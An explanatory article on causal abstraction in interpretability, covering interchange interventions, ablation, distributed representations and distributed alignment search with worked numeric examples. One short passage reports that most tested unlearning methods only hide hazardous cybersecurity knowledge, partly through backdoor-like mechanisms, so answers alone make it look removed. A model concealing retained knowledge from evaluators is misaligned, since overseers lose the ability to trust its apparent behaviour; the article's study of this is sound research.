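# Causal abstraction and distributed interchange interventions for concepts spread across many components of a neural network

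## Neural networks as causal models, and the question of one variable in many parts

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated causal system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2025). It is now also a foundation for interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. To test whether an algorithm describes a network, researchers change a quantity inside the algorithm, change the matching part of the network, and check whether the two still give the same answer.

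The "matching part" of a network can be hard to define because the network may represent one concept, such as the country a city is in, across many neurons and several layers, sometimes in duplicate. It is then unclear whether the network has one internal variable for that concept, several, or none.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. A neuron multiplies the activations it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, from the input layer through hidden layers to the output layer. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones, without anyone deciding in advance what a hidden neuron will represent.

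Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads bring information from other positions to the current one, while feed-forward blocks, also known as MLP blocks, work on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, and later layers take the total as input. Language model researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each of these neurons adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's current activation, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

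Heads and neurons all add their outputs to a shared sum, so a dozen of them at different depths can change that sum in the same direction. A concept can therefore be represented in many places. A place where a researcher intervenes is called a site, and it can be a neuron, a group of neurons, a head, a layer, a token position or some combination of these.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

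Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A neural network already fits this definition, with activations as the variables and weighted sums as the mechanisms. The network is the low-level model, and the high-level model is an algorithm proposed to describe it, with a handful of variables that people can understand.

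An algorithm can add three numbers x, y and z in two steps, first computing S = x + y and then outputting S + z. S is its only intermediate variable. Suppose a network has learned the same task, and a researcher suspects that one hidden neuron, H, has the same causal role as S.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant, leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm has S = 3 and outputs 6. If S is forced to 9, the output becomes 12, and x and y no longer affect it. Researchers can intervene this way on any activation in a network, exactly and as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

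The researcher doesn't know in advance what number to put into H, because the network might encode a sum of nine as 0.31 or as −4. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the value from the network itself. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and records the activation of H. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replacing H's activation with the recorded value and leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. In the same intervention on the algorithm, S comes from the source and is 9, z comes from the base and is 3, and the output is 12.

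The network outputs 6 on the base input and 15 on the source input. If it also outputs 12 after the swap, that is good evidence that H carried the sum of the first two numbers from the source run into the base run. If H had carried only x, and y and z had reached the output by another route, the swap would have produced 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and count. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, b for the base and s for the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs (b, s) for which

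N(b, with H set to its value on s) = A(b, with S set to its value on s).

If the base and source inputs are always the same, swapping activations changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reduces to ordinary task accuracy. IIA tests the network's internal computation only when some pairs have different inputs.

When a task is small enough, researchers can test every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task about four shapes, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. With three kinds of shape there are 81 inputs, and so 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source. Their network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this, so studies normally compute IIA over a chosen dataset of input pairs, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* does for the language model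 Llama. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, concludes that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

Much of the literature calls the same operation activation patching, though some authors stretch that term to cover ablation as well.

### Ablation

Ablation is the older and less precise method, similar to lesion studies in neuroscience. The researcher disrupts a component's activation and checks whether the network performs worse. Common versions set the activation to zero or to its mean over a dataset, add random noise, or substitute the value from an unrelated input.

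If H in the adding network holds the sum, then zeroing it changes the answer for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 3, and setting it to a mean of, say, 10 changes the answer to 13. These results show that H matters but not what it carries, because ablating a neuron that held only x would also spoil the answer. An interchange can tell the two cases apart because the algorithm predicts that the new answer will be exactly 12. Ablation that substitutes values from another input is mechanically an interchange, but it lacks this advantage because the experimenter measures only how far performance falls, without an algorithm that predicts the new answer.

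### Localist and distributed representation

The adding example was easy because one variable sat in one neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing*, called this a local representation, in which each thing the network represents has its own computing element. They argued for an alternative in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element takes part in representing many things. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this into a general hypothesis about intuitive thought, in which concepts are "complex patterns of activity over many units". A standard illustration is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it represented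 consonants and vowels as two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, with no single unit for either.

There are two claims here, and they can come apart: one neuron can serve several concepts, and one concept can use several neurons. A two-neuron network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows both at once. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden neurons, with rounded weights, are

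H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" when H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8. The four possible sums are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so it is always right.

The interchange test refutes the hypothesis that H1 is the neuron for p, which the weights might suggest. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. An algorithm that takes p from the source now has two 1s and answers "true". The network takes H1 = 0.60 from the source and keeps H2 = 0.94 from the base. Their sum, 1.54, is less than 1.8, so the network answers "false". This is the only failure among the sixteen possible pairs, so the wrong hypothesis still has an IIA of 15/16, or about 94 percent. An IIA in the nineties therefore does not by itself show that a hypothesis is correct. Ablation is even less informative on this network. Setting either neuron to zero or to its mean makes the network answer "false"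 to every input, which doesn't show which neuron has to do with p.

A particular combination of H1 and H2 does carry p. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the 2023 paper, looks for such combinations. Earlier applications of causal abstraction could not find them because they gave each high-level variable its own separate group of neurons. They were localist in a somewhat wider sense than Hinton's, and the groups could be large. In the handcrafted network for shapes, four hidden neurons together carry whether the first pair matches, and four others carry whether the second pair does. This alignment is still localist because the groups do not overlap. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), researchers typically consider the assumption that concepts line up with neurons too strong for deep networks.

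Researchers disagree about how distributed real language models are. For years the standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that most neurons are legible. Other work supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate activations into readable pieces. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts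 at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This evidence concerns the first claim, that one neuron serves several concepts. The second claim, that one concept is spread across many neurons, looks much stronger. The same study by Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This is only indirect evidence because it counts neurons per token, not per concept. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, though, a network could still carry a single concept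 in hundreds of them.

### Two readings of the question

A network can use many neurons for one concept in two ways that behave quite differently. In the network for p and q, each neuron holds only part of the information, whereas a redundant network holds all of it more than once. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, H and H′, which both equal x + y, and its output is their average plus z. Reading either neuron is enough to learn the sum, but both must be swapped to produce the output that the algorithm requires. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping H alone gives (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, while swapping both gives the required 12.

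One could say that this network has two internal variables for x + y, since an experimenter can set them to different values, and that the algorithm's S is just a convenient way of talking about the pair. One could also say that it has a single variable that exists in two places, in which case redundancy shows only that the variable has no single location. People who call a concept "distributed" or "redundant" often move from the claim that a variable has no single location to the much stronger claim that there is no such variable, but an argument for the first claim need not support the second.

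Causal abstraction seems to favour the modest claim but does not settle the matter. An alignment (the assignment of network parts to high-level variables) may assign both neurons to S as a set, but in some networks several different sets of parts pass the test, which leaves open which of them is the variable. A variable's location also depends on the scale at which one examines the network. Hinton and colleagues described their own representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In their example, a network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions. No unit in it stands for chimpanzees, but there is a definite module for whoever does the liking.

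One adequate site is enough to read a concept, but editing it requires changing every part of the network that carries it. Shone and Dunlap picked out individual neurons as detectors of harmful text, and these generally beat keyword search, though they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For this purpose, it did not matter how many other neurons carried the same information. It does matter for editing. In the redundant adding network, someone who changes one neuron and misses the other gets 9, which is neither the old answer nor the intended one. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of those they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, though someone who judged by the model's answers alone would have thought it was gone. They attribute some of this hiding to mechanisms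 that resemble backdoors, so redundant copies may not be the explanation in that case.

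## How causal abstraction assigns one variable to a set of parts

A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but a physicist can describe it with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Temperature is a property of the molecules collectively, and raising it raises the pressure in a sealed container. The theory of causal abstraction sets conditions under which a summary of many small parts itself counts as a cause. The same problem arises on a small scale when two neurons jointly represent a sum.

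### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed the test on which later work builds. A detailed model and a coarse model are consistent if they agree about the effects of interventions. To compare them, one needs two maps. The map τ turns each complete state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and the map ω turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. Write N[i] for the values that all variables of the network N take under intervention i. Then the algorithm A is an exact transformation of N if, for every permitted intervention i,

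τ(N[i]) = A[ω(i)].

In words, there are two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. (This is the version that Geiger and colleagues use for networks without randomness. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote theirs for probability distributions.)

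The map ω must meet two conditions. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, and if one detailed intervention extends another, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without the second condition, a detailed model with no interventions can correspond to a coarse model in which an intervention has already fixed a variable.

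They also proved that averages pass the test in a simple kind of linear system, provided every cause has the same total effect. Suppose two causes W1 and W2 have two effects, Z1 = 2W1 and Z2 = W1 + 3W2. One extra unit of either cause adds 3 to the effects in total. Setting the causes to (5, 5) gives effects of 10 and 20, while setting them to (10, 0) gives 20 and 10. In both cases the average cause is 5 and the average effect is 15, so "the average cause" is a sound variable. If Z2 were W1 + 4W2 instead, the same two settings would produce average effects of 17.5 and 15, so the average cause would no longer determine the average effect.

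Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the test for an exact transformation too easy to pass. Their counterexample works for any two unrelated models, such as one of the weather and one of a bank. The outside conditions are fixed so that each model has only one possible outcome, and the only intervention allowed is the empty one, which changes nothing. If τ maps every state of the weather model to the bank model's one outcome, the bank model is an exact transformation of the weather model. A similar map in the other direction makes the weather model an exact transformation of the bank model.

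They therefore tightened the definition in steps. The equation must hold whatever the probabilities of the outside conditions, and τ must determine ω, so that nobody can choose the two separately to hide a mismatch. Every high-level state must have a low-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must be possible. The strictest of these notions, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion in the field, and Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

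### Cells and value maps

In Geiger and colleagues' version, a researcher who thinks that an algorithm describes a network has to supply an alignment. It consists of

- a cell for each high-level variable, which is a non-empty set of low-level variables that shares no member with any other cell;
- a leftover cell, possibly empty, for low-level variables that have no counterpart in the algorithm;
- a value map for each high-level variable, which turns the combined values in its cell into a value of that variable.

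Applying the value maps cell by cell gives both τ and ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if it is an exact transformation under τ and ω.

Take the adding algorithm again, with S = x + y, and a network that outputs the sum of three hidden neurons, H1 = x, H2 = y and H3 = z. Let the cell for S be {H1, H2}, with addition as its value map, and put H3 in the leftover cell. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing H1 and H2 with their source values gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm requires. Setting the pair by hand to (9, 0) or (2, 7) also gives 12, because both pairs make S equal 9. The algorithm describes this network exactly, even though no single neuron contains S.

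The map ω covers only interventions on whole cells. Swapping H1 alone gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which isn't evidence against the alignment because the algorithm makes no prediction about half of S. An example from Beckers and Halpern shows why. Two advertisements influence 99 voters, who are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total. If someone forces voter 3 to vote yes, the other 32 members of the group still respond to the advertisements. In the high-level model, fixing the group's total would cut off the advertisements' influence, and leaving the total alone would ignore the forced vote. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes such a change as only a partial intervention on the high-level variable.

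Patching neurons one at a time therefore does not test a hypothesis about a cell of several neurons. The theory also does not require a variable to have a single location. A cell may contain one neuron or thousands, and its members need not be neighbours. They may be two copies of the same quantity or lie in different layers, though merging across layers can create circular dependencies between variables in the high-level model.

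Even with this freedom, a choice of cell can fail the test, because a cell can be too large as well as too small. If the cell for S also included H3, an interchange would also copy z from the source, and the output would be 15 instead of 12. Cells also cannot overlap, so an alignment cannot include a neuron that helps represent two variables unless the researcher first rotates the space of neurons into new coordinates.

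### Total and partial value maps

Beckers and Halpern require every value map to be total, so each combination of values in a cell must correspond to some value of the high-level variable. Addition meets this requirement, since any two numbers have a sum. Real networks seldom do, because a neuron can take any of a continuous range of values while the variable it helps to represent may have only two or three. In Geiger and colleagues' handcrafted network for shapes, a pair of input neurons encodes each shape. One of the three shapes is encoded as (0.682, 0.333), and pairs of numbers other than the three in use do not represent any shape. Geiger and colleagues therefore let value maps be partial, with some combinations left undefined.

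To build the map for hidden neurons, the researcher runs the network on an input, records the values in the cell, and pairs them with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. The map is undefined for combinations of values that no input produces. Sometimes no such map exists. For example, if the proposed cell for S contains only H1, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3) both put a 1 in the cell, but S is 3 on the first and 6 on the second. A map cannot send 1 to both 3 and 6, so the hypothesis fails before any intervention on a hidden neuron.

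Partial maps make abstraction easier to achieve but weaken what it establishes. Suppose the inputs to the adding network are always single digits, so no run puts 40 in H1 and −31 in H2. Under the total map, this combination still gives S the value 9, so the network must output 12 when z = 3. Under the partial map, the hypothesis doesn't cover this combination, so any output is compatible with it. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the values they insert into a cell always come from a real run. But an alignment with partial maps guarantees nothing about how a model behaves when it is steered by pushing its activations beyond their normal range.

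### Three operations and a network that computes a maximum

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment is a combination of three operations. Marginalization removes the variables in the leftover cell and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge turns each remaining cell into one variable, whose values are the combinations of values that the cell's variables can take. Value merge then groups those combinations and turns each group into one value.

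They illustrate the operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its hidden neurons use ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

The output is Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2. On the input (5, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 4, 0 and 6, and the output is 5.

Marginalizing Y3 makes Z depend directly on x1 and x2, with Z = (Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2)/2. The leftover cell can therefore include parts that matter a great deal to the network, as Y3 did, because their contribution is absorbed into the formulas that remain. The variable merge combines Y1 and Y2 into a single variable Y\*, whose values are pairs of numbers. Finally, the value merge reduces Y\* to 1 if Y1 is positive and to 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the condition as Y1 ≥ 0, which is true of every input after ReLU, so the intended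 condition must be Y1 > 0.) The result is a simple algorithm that finds which input is larger and outputs it.

Only the first two steps are constructive abstractions of the step before, though Geiger and colleagues present every step as one. The final algorithm agrees with the network when a researcher changes only the inputs, but not when the researcher intervenes on Y\*. An interchange with the base (5, 1) and the source (2, 9) shows this. The source run gives Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 7.

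| Model | Formula for Z | Z on (5, 1) | Z on (5, 1) with Y1 and Y2 from (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| After marginalization | (Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2)/2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| After variable merge | the same, with Y\* = (Y1, Y2) | 5 | 6.5 |
| After value merge | x1 if Y\* = 1, x2 if Y\* = 0 | 5 | 1 |

The value merge kept which number is larger but discarded the size of the gap, which the output depends on. The output depends on Y1 and Y2 only through their total, Y1 + Y2, which always equals the gap between the two numbers. Merging all pairs with the same total into one value therefore fixes the example. The high-level variable is then the gap G, and the algorithm is Z = (G + x1 + x2)/2. On the interchange in the table, G is 7 and Z is (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5, as in the network.

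So the natural description of how this network works is wrong. You can tell from Y1 and Y2 which number is larger, but the network doesn't use that fact to produce its output. An algorithm can give the right answer on every input without describing how the network computes it. If the inputs were random real numbers, the "which is larger" algorithm would have perfect task accuracy and an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about zero.

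### How much detail a variable can lose

Merging values is safe when they have the same effects. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives this condition for medical treatments, where several levels of a treatment can be merged if they lead to the same outcomes. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), by Xia and Bareinboim, calls the general form the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if replacing one with the other changes nothing downstream that the high-level model describes.

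In a well-known 1992 example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Geiger and colleagues consider it misleading to name crimson as the cause, since this suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the pigeon, so a value merge can combine them into the single value "red".

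But the fine-grained model, with a separate value for every shade, also satisfies the commuting equation, so causal abstraction permits both descriptions. For Geiger and colleagues, the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation, and they favour causes that are proportional to their effects, with no more detail than makes a difference. Similarly, if a group of neurons in a language model distinguishes Paris from Lyon but the later layers treat the two alike, a researcher can correctly call the variable "city" or "country". A claim that a network has exactly one variable in a certain place is incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

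Total cholesterol is the standard example of a merge that goes wrong, used by Spirtes and Scheines in 2004 and later by Rubenstein and colleagues. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the current consensus, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

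Xia and Bareinboim give a simplified version with numbers. LDL and HDL are each either low (0) or high (1), and total cholesterol is their sum. A person with high LDL and low HDL gets heart disease with probability 0.9, and a person with low LDL and high HDL with probability 0.1, but both have a total of 1. The intervention "set total cholesterol to 1" is therefore ambiguous, because it can be carried out in two ways that lead to different probabilities of heart disease. A high-level model that contains only the total must give a single probability, so it cannot match both. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), reversing the arrow so that heart disease causes total cholesterol also gives an invalid model.

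The failure is only partial. A total of 0 or 2 can come about in just one way, so each gives a definite probability of heart disease, which is 0.1 for both in Xia and Bareinboim's model. This fits a remark in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) that the invariance condition isn't necessary for applications that don't need the two models to agree on every causal question.

Xia and Bareinboim's own proposal, which they call projected abstraction, keeps the coarse variable and changes what it means to set it. Setting the high-level variable to a value v no longer corresponds to one low-level intervention. It corresponds to a random choice among all the cell's settings c that count as v, with probabilities

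P(c | the value map sends c to v, and the causes of the cell have their current values).

In the cholesterol model, the two ways of reaching a total of 1 are equally likely whatever the diet, so setting the total to 1 gives heart disease with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This probability is now well defined, but it averages two groups of people whose probabilities of heart disease are 0.9 and 0.1.

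Their main example shows that merging options can also force the coarse model to add an arrow. Two insurance companies each sell two cheap plans, a good one that pays 90 percent of claims and a bad one that pays 10 percent. Among customers on cheap plans, 80 percent have the good plan at the first company, but only 20 percent do at the second. If the two plans are merged into "a cheap plan", the share of claims paid is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. The coarse model needs an extra arrow from the company straight to the claim, because "a cheap plan" doesn't specify which of the two plans a customer has.

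Projected abstraction is useful in medicine or economics, where the details may be impossible to observe. It is less useful for neural networks, since a researcher can observe every activation and choose a finer variable instead. The probabilities also come from the distribution of inputs, so a projected description of a network could change if that distribution changes, even if the weights stay the same.

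### Approximate abstraction

Even a well-chosen high-level model rarely satisfies the commuting equation exactly. Beckers and colleagues point to the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. Earlier researchers had derived a high-level model of it from detailed maps of wind speed and sea temperature, and its predictions were close to the actual outcomes but not exact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes interpretability research on large networks as aiming for approximate abstraction.

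To measure how far a high-level model is from exact, Geiger and colleagues have the researcher choose a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a summary statistic such as the mean. With the mean, the score is

the average, over interventions i drawn from P, of Sim(τ(N[i]), A[ω(i)]).

These are the two sides of the commuting equation, but the researcher now measures how closely they agree instead of requiring them to be equal.

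In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. If τ rounds each number down, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, becomes 40. The high-level model is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues use the largest error instead of the average, which gives 10. The models match exactly for the other 55 percent of pairs.

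IIA is the version of this score that counts exact matches. Sim is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise, P is a distribution over interchange interventions, and the statistic is the mean. IIA is a weaker test than the full equation because it ignores every variable except the output and averages over whichever pairs of inputs the researcher chose. The false hypothesis that H1 carries p, which scored 94 percent over all sixteen pairs, would score 100 percent on a dataset without the one pair that refutes it and zero on a dataset containing only that pair. Under the worst-case measure, the hypothesis fails completely on any dataset that includes that pair.

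## Variables carried by a direction across neurons: distributed alignment search

In the small network that computes "p and q", neither hidden neuron passes the interchange test for p on all sixteen pairs of inputs, because each neuron mixes p with q. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the input (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back separates p from q.

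### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Write the network's output as O = H1 + H2 − 1.8, which means "true" when O is positive. To undo the rotation, Geiger and colleagues replace the two neurons with two new coordinates:

Y1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2

Y2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

Substituting the formulas for H1 and H2 gives Y1 = p and Y2 = q. A researcher can now swap Y1 instead of H1. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), an algorithm that takes p from the source outputs "true".

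| Step | Swapping neuron H1 | Swapping coordinate Y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values on the base | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−0.34, 0.94) |
| Hidden values on the source | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Rotated values | not used | base (0, 1), source (1, 1) |
| Values after the swap | (0.60, 0.94) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated back | not used | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Output O | −0.26, "false" | 0.08, "true" |

Swapping Y1 in the other fifteen pairs also produces the hidden values that the network would have on an input with the source's p and the base's q, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rises from 94 to 100 percent.

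The same swap can be written without any rotation. It adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the base's hidden values:

new (H1, H2) = old (H1, H2) + (source p − base p) × (0.94, 0.34)

So one direction across both neurons carries p, and another, (−0.34, 0.94), carries q. Because the two directions are at right angles, changing p this way does not change q.

### The general definition

A distributed interchange intervention does this for any group of neurons. Let h be the list of their activations, and let R be an invertible function that turns h into a list of new coordinates. The researcher divides these coordinates into one block for each high-level variable and a leftover block for everything else. For one variable and one source, the intervention replaces the base's activations with

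h_new = R⁻¹(the variable's block from R(h_source), with all other blocks from R(h_base)).

When there are several source inputs, each variable's block can come from a different one. Geiger and colleagues call this a soft intervention because the activations still depend partly on the base input.

R must be a bijection, meaning that each pattern of activations corresponds to exactly one set of coordinates and vice versa. The change of coordinates therefore loses no information and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. R translates the network into an equivalent causal model with different variables, and the rules of constructive abstraction apply to that model. Cells still cannot overlap, but they now consist of coordinates, so Y1 and Y2 are separate cells even though both depend on the same two neurons.

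Any invertible R satisfies the definition. In practice researchers nearly always use rotations, and nonlinear maps bring difficulties of their own.

### How the search works

The right rotation was easy to find here because Geiger and colleagues had built the network around it. Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent, the method used to train networks by reducing error step by step.

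1. The researcher writes down a high-level algorithm, picks a layer of the network and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable gets.
2. The researcher uses the algorithm to make training examples. Each consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. The program performs the distributed interchange with its current rotation and computes a loss from the network's output. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.
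4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen.
5. The researcher computes IIA on pairs that the search did not train on.

Training uses the loss instead of IIA because IIA only counts right and wrong answers. A small rotation of the axes usually leaves that count unchanged, so the gradient of IIA is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it.

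The rotation is an orthogonal matrix, so it turns the axes without changing lengths or angles. Since the network is frozen, training the rotation cannot make it implement the algorithm. Training can only find directions that already have the required effect when their values are swapped, though these are not always directions that the network uses in its ordinary operation.

For a layer of 32 neurons, Geiger and colleagues' search took 502 seconds, whereas they estimate that testing every possible set of 16 neurons would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. But the size of the rotation matrix limits the search. Rotating 512 activations requires a matrix with about 260,000 entries, and rotating all token positions of a small language model together would require one with 15.4 billion. Their language model experiment therefore searched only a single token position and could not have found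 a variable spread over several.

### Equality

The main test of DAS used the same task as the handcrafted shape network, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. This time Geiger and colleagues trained a network on examples, with random vectors as the objects, until it answered every test input correctly. The network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons.

They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. The second computes only whether the left pair matches as an intermediate step. The third stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step.

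In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality variables and 0.99 for the one with only the left variable. These results are compatible because the one-variable algorithm is a coarser description of the same process. For the identity of the first object, DAS got no higher than 0.55 in any layer, where chance is about 0.50. The best score for the pair of equality variables fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, probably because the network has by then merged the two results into its answer.

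Two baselines used whole neurons. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60 for the two equality variables. The other baseline started from the learned rotation and replaced each rotated coordinate with the neuron that contributed most to it, which gave 0.73. The brute-force search missed this better alignment because it tried only runs of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Other localist alignments may score above 0.73. Still, the rotation scored perfectly and neither whole-neuron baseline came close, which is good evidence that this network's equality variables don't align with its neurons.

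### Entailment

For the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "someone is in a taxi" implies "someone is in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication. "People are not playing sitars" does not imply "people are not playing instruments", because they may be playing some other instrument. The proposed algorithm has two yes-or-no variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, and the other records whether the sentences contain a negation, in which case the algorithm flips the answer.

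BERT's classifier reads the vector at one special token, so the search looked there. In layer 9, DAS found 256 directions for the word relation and 256 for negation, out of 768 in all, with an IIA of 1.00. The localist alignment closest to the learned one scored 0.51. (The brute-force figures for this experiment are identical in every cell to those for the equality network, which looks like a copying error.)

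These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and from the best of three runs. This hardly matters for the equality network, since a rotation of 16 neurons has 256 matrix entries and the search used 640,000 examples. It could matter more for BERT, because the matrix has about 590,000 entries and the search used 24,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on separate pairs during training in both experiments.

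### A variable that comes apart

Suppose layer 9 of BERT stores two words but does not represent whether the first entails the second. If we swapped in the source's pair of words, later layers could compute the source's entailment relation from them. The IIA for "entailment" would then be 100 percent even though nothing at that site had computed entailment.

Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation. They froze the first and ran DAS again inside the subspace it had found, looking for a subspace half the size that carried the identity of just one input. For example, the base pair might be "dog" and "mammal", and the source's second word might be "poodle". If the original subspace holds only a yes or no, no part of it can carry "poodle" into the base run. If it holds both words, swapping the half that carries the second word should produce "dog" and "poodle", and the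 answer should change because not every dog is a poodle.

| Best IIA | Equality network, layer 1 | BERT, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both proposed variables | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closest localist alignment | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Identity of one input, inside the subspace for the relation | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The entailment variable splits almost perfectly into representations of two words, and Geiger and colleagues describe it as a "data structure" containing both. The equality variable doesn't split, so they conclude that the equality network has abstracted the relation from the objects being compared.

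The positive result is stronger than the negative one because a successful swap of one word shows that the network represents that word. A failed search shows only that no rotation of the chosen size worked. But the equality network also failed the identity test when DAS searched the whole layer, which makes an undetected representation of the first object less likely.

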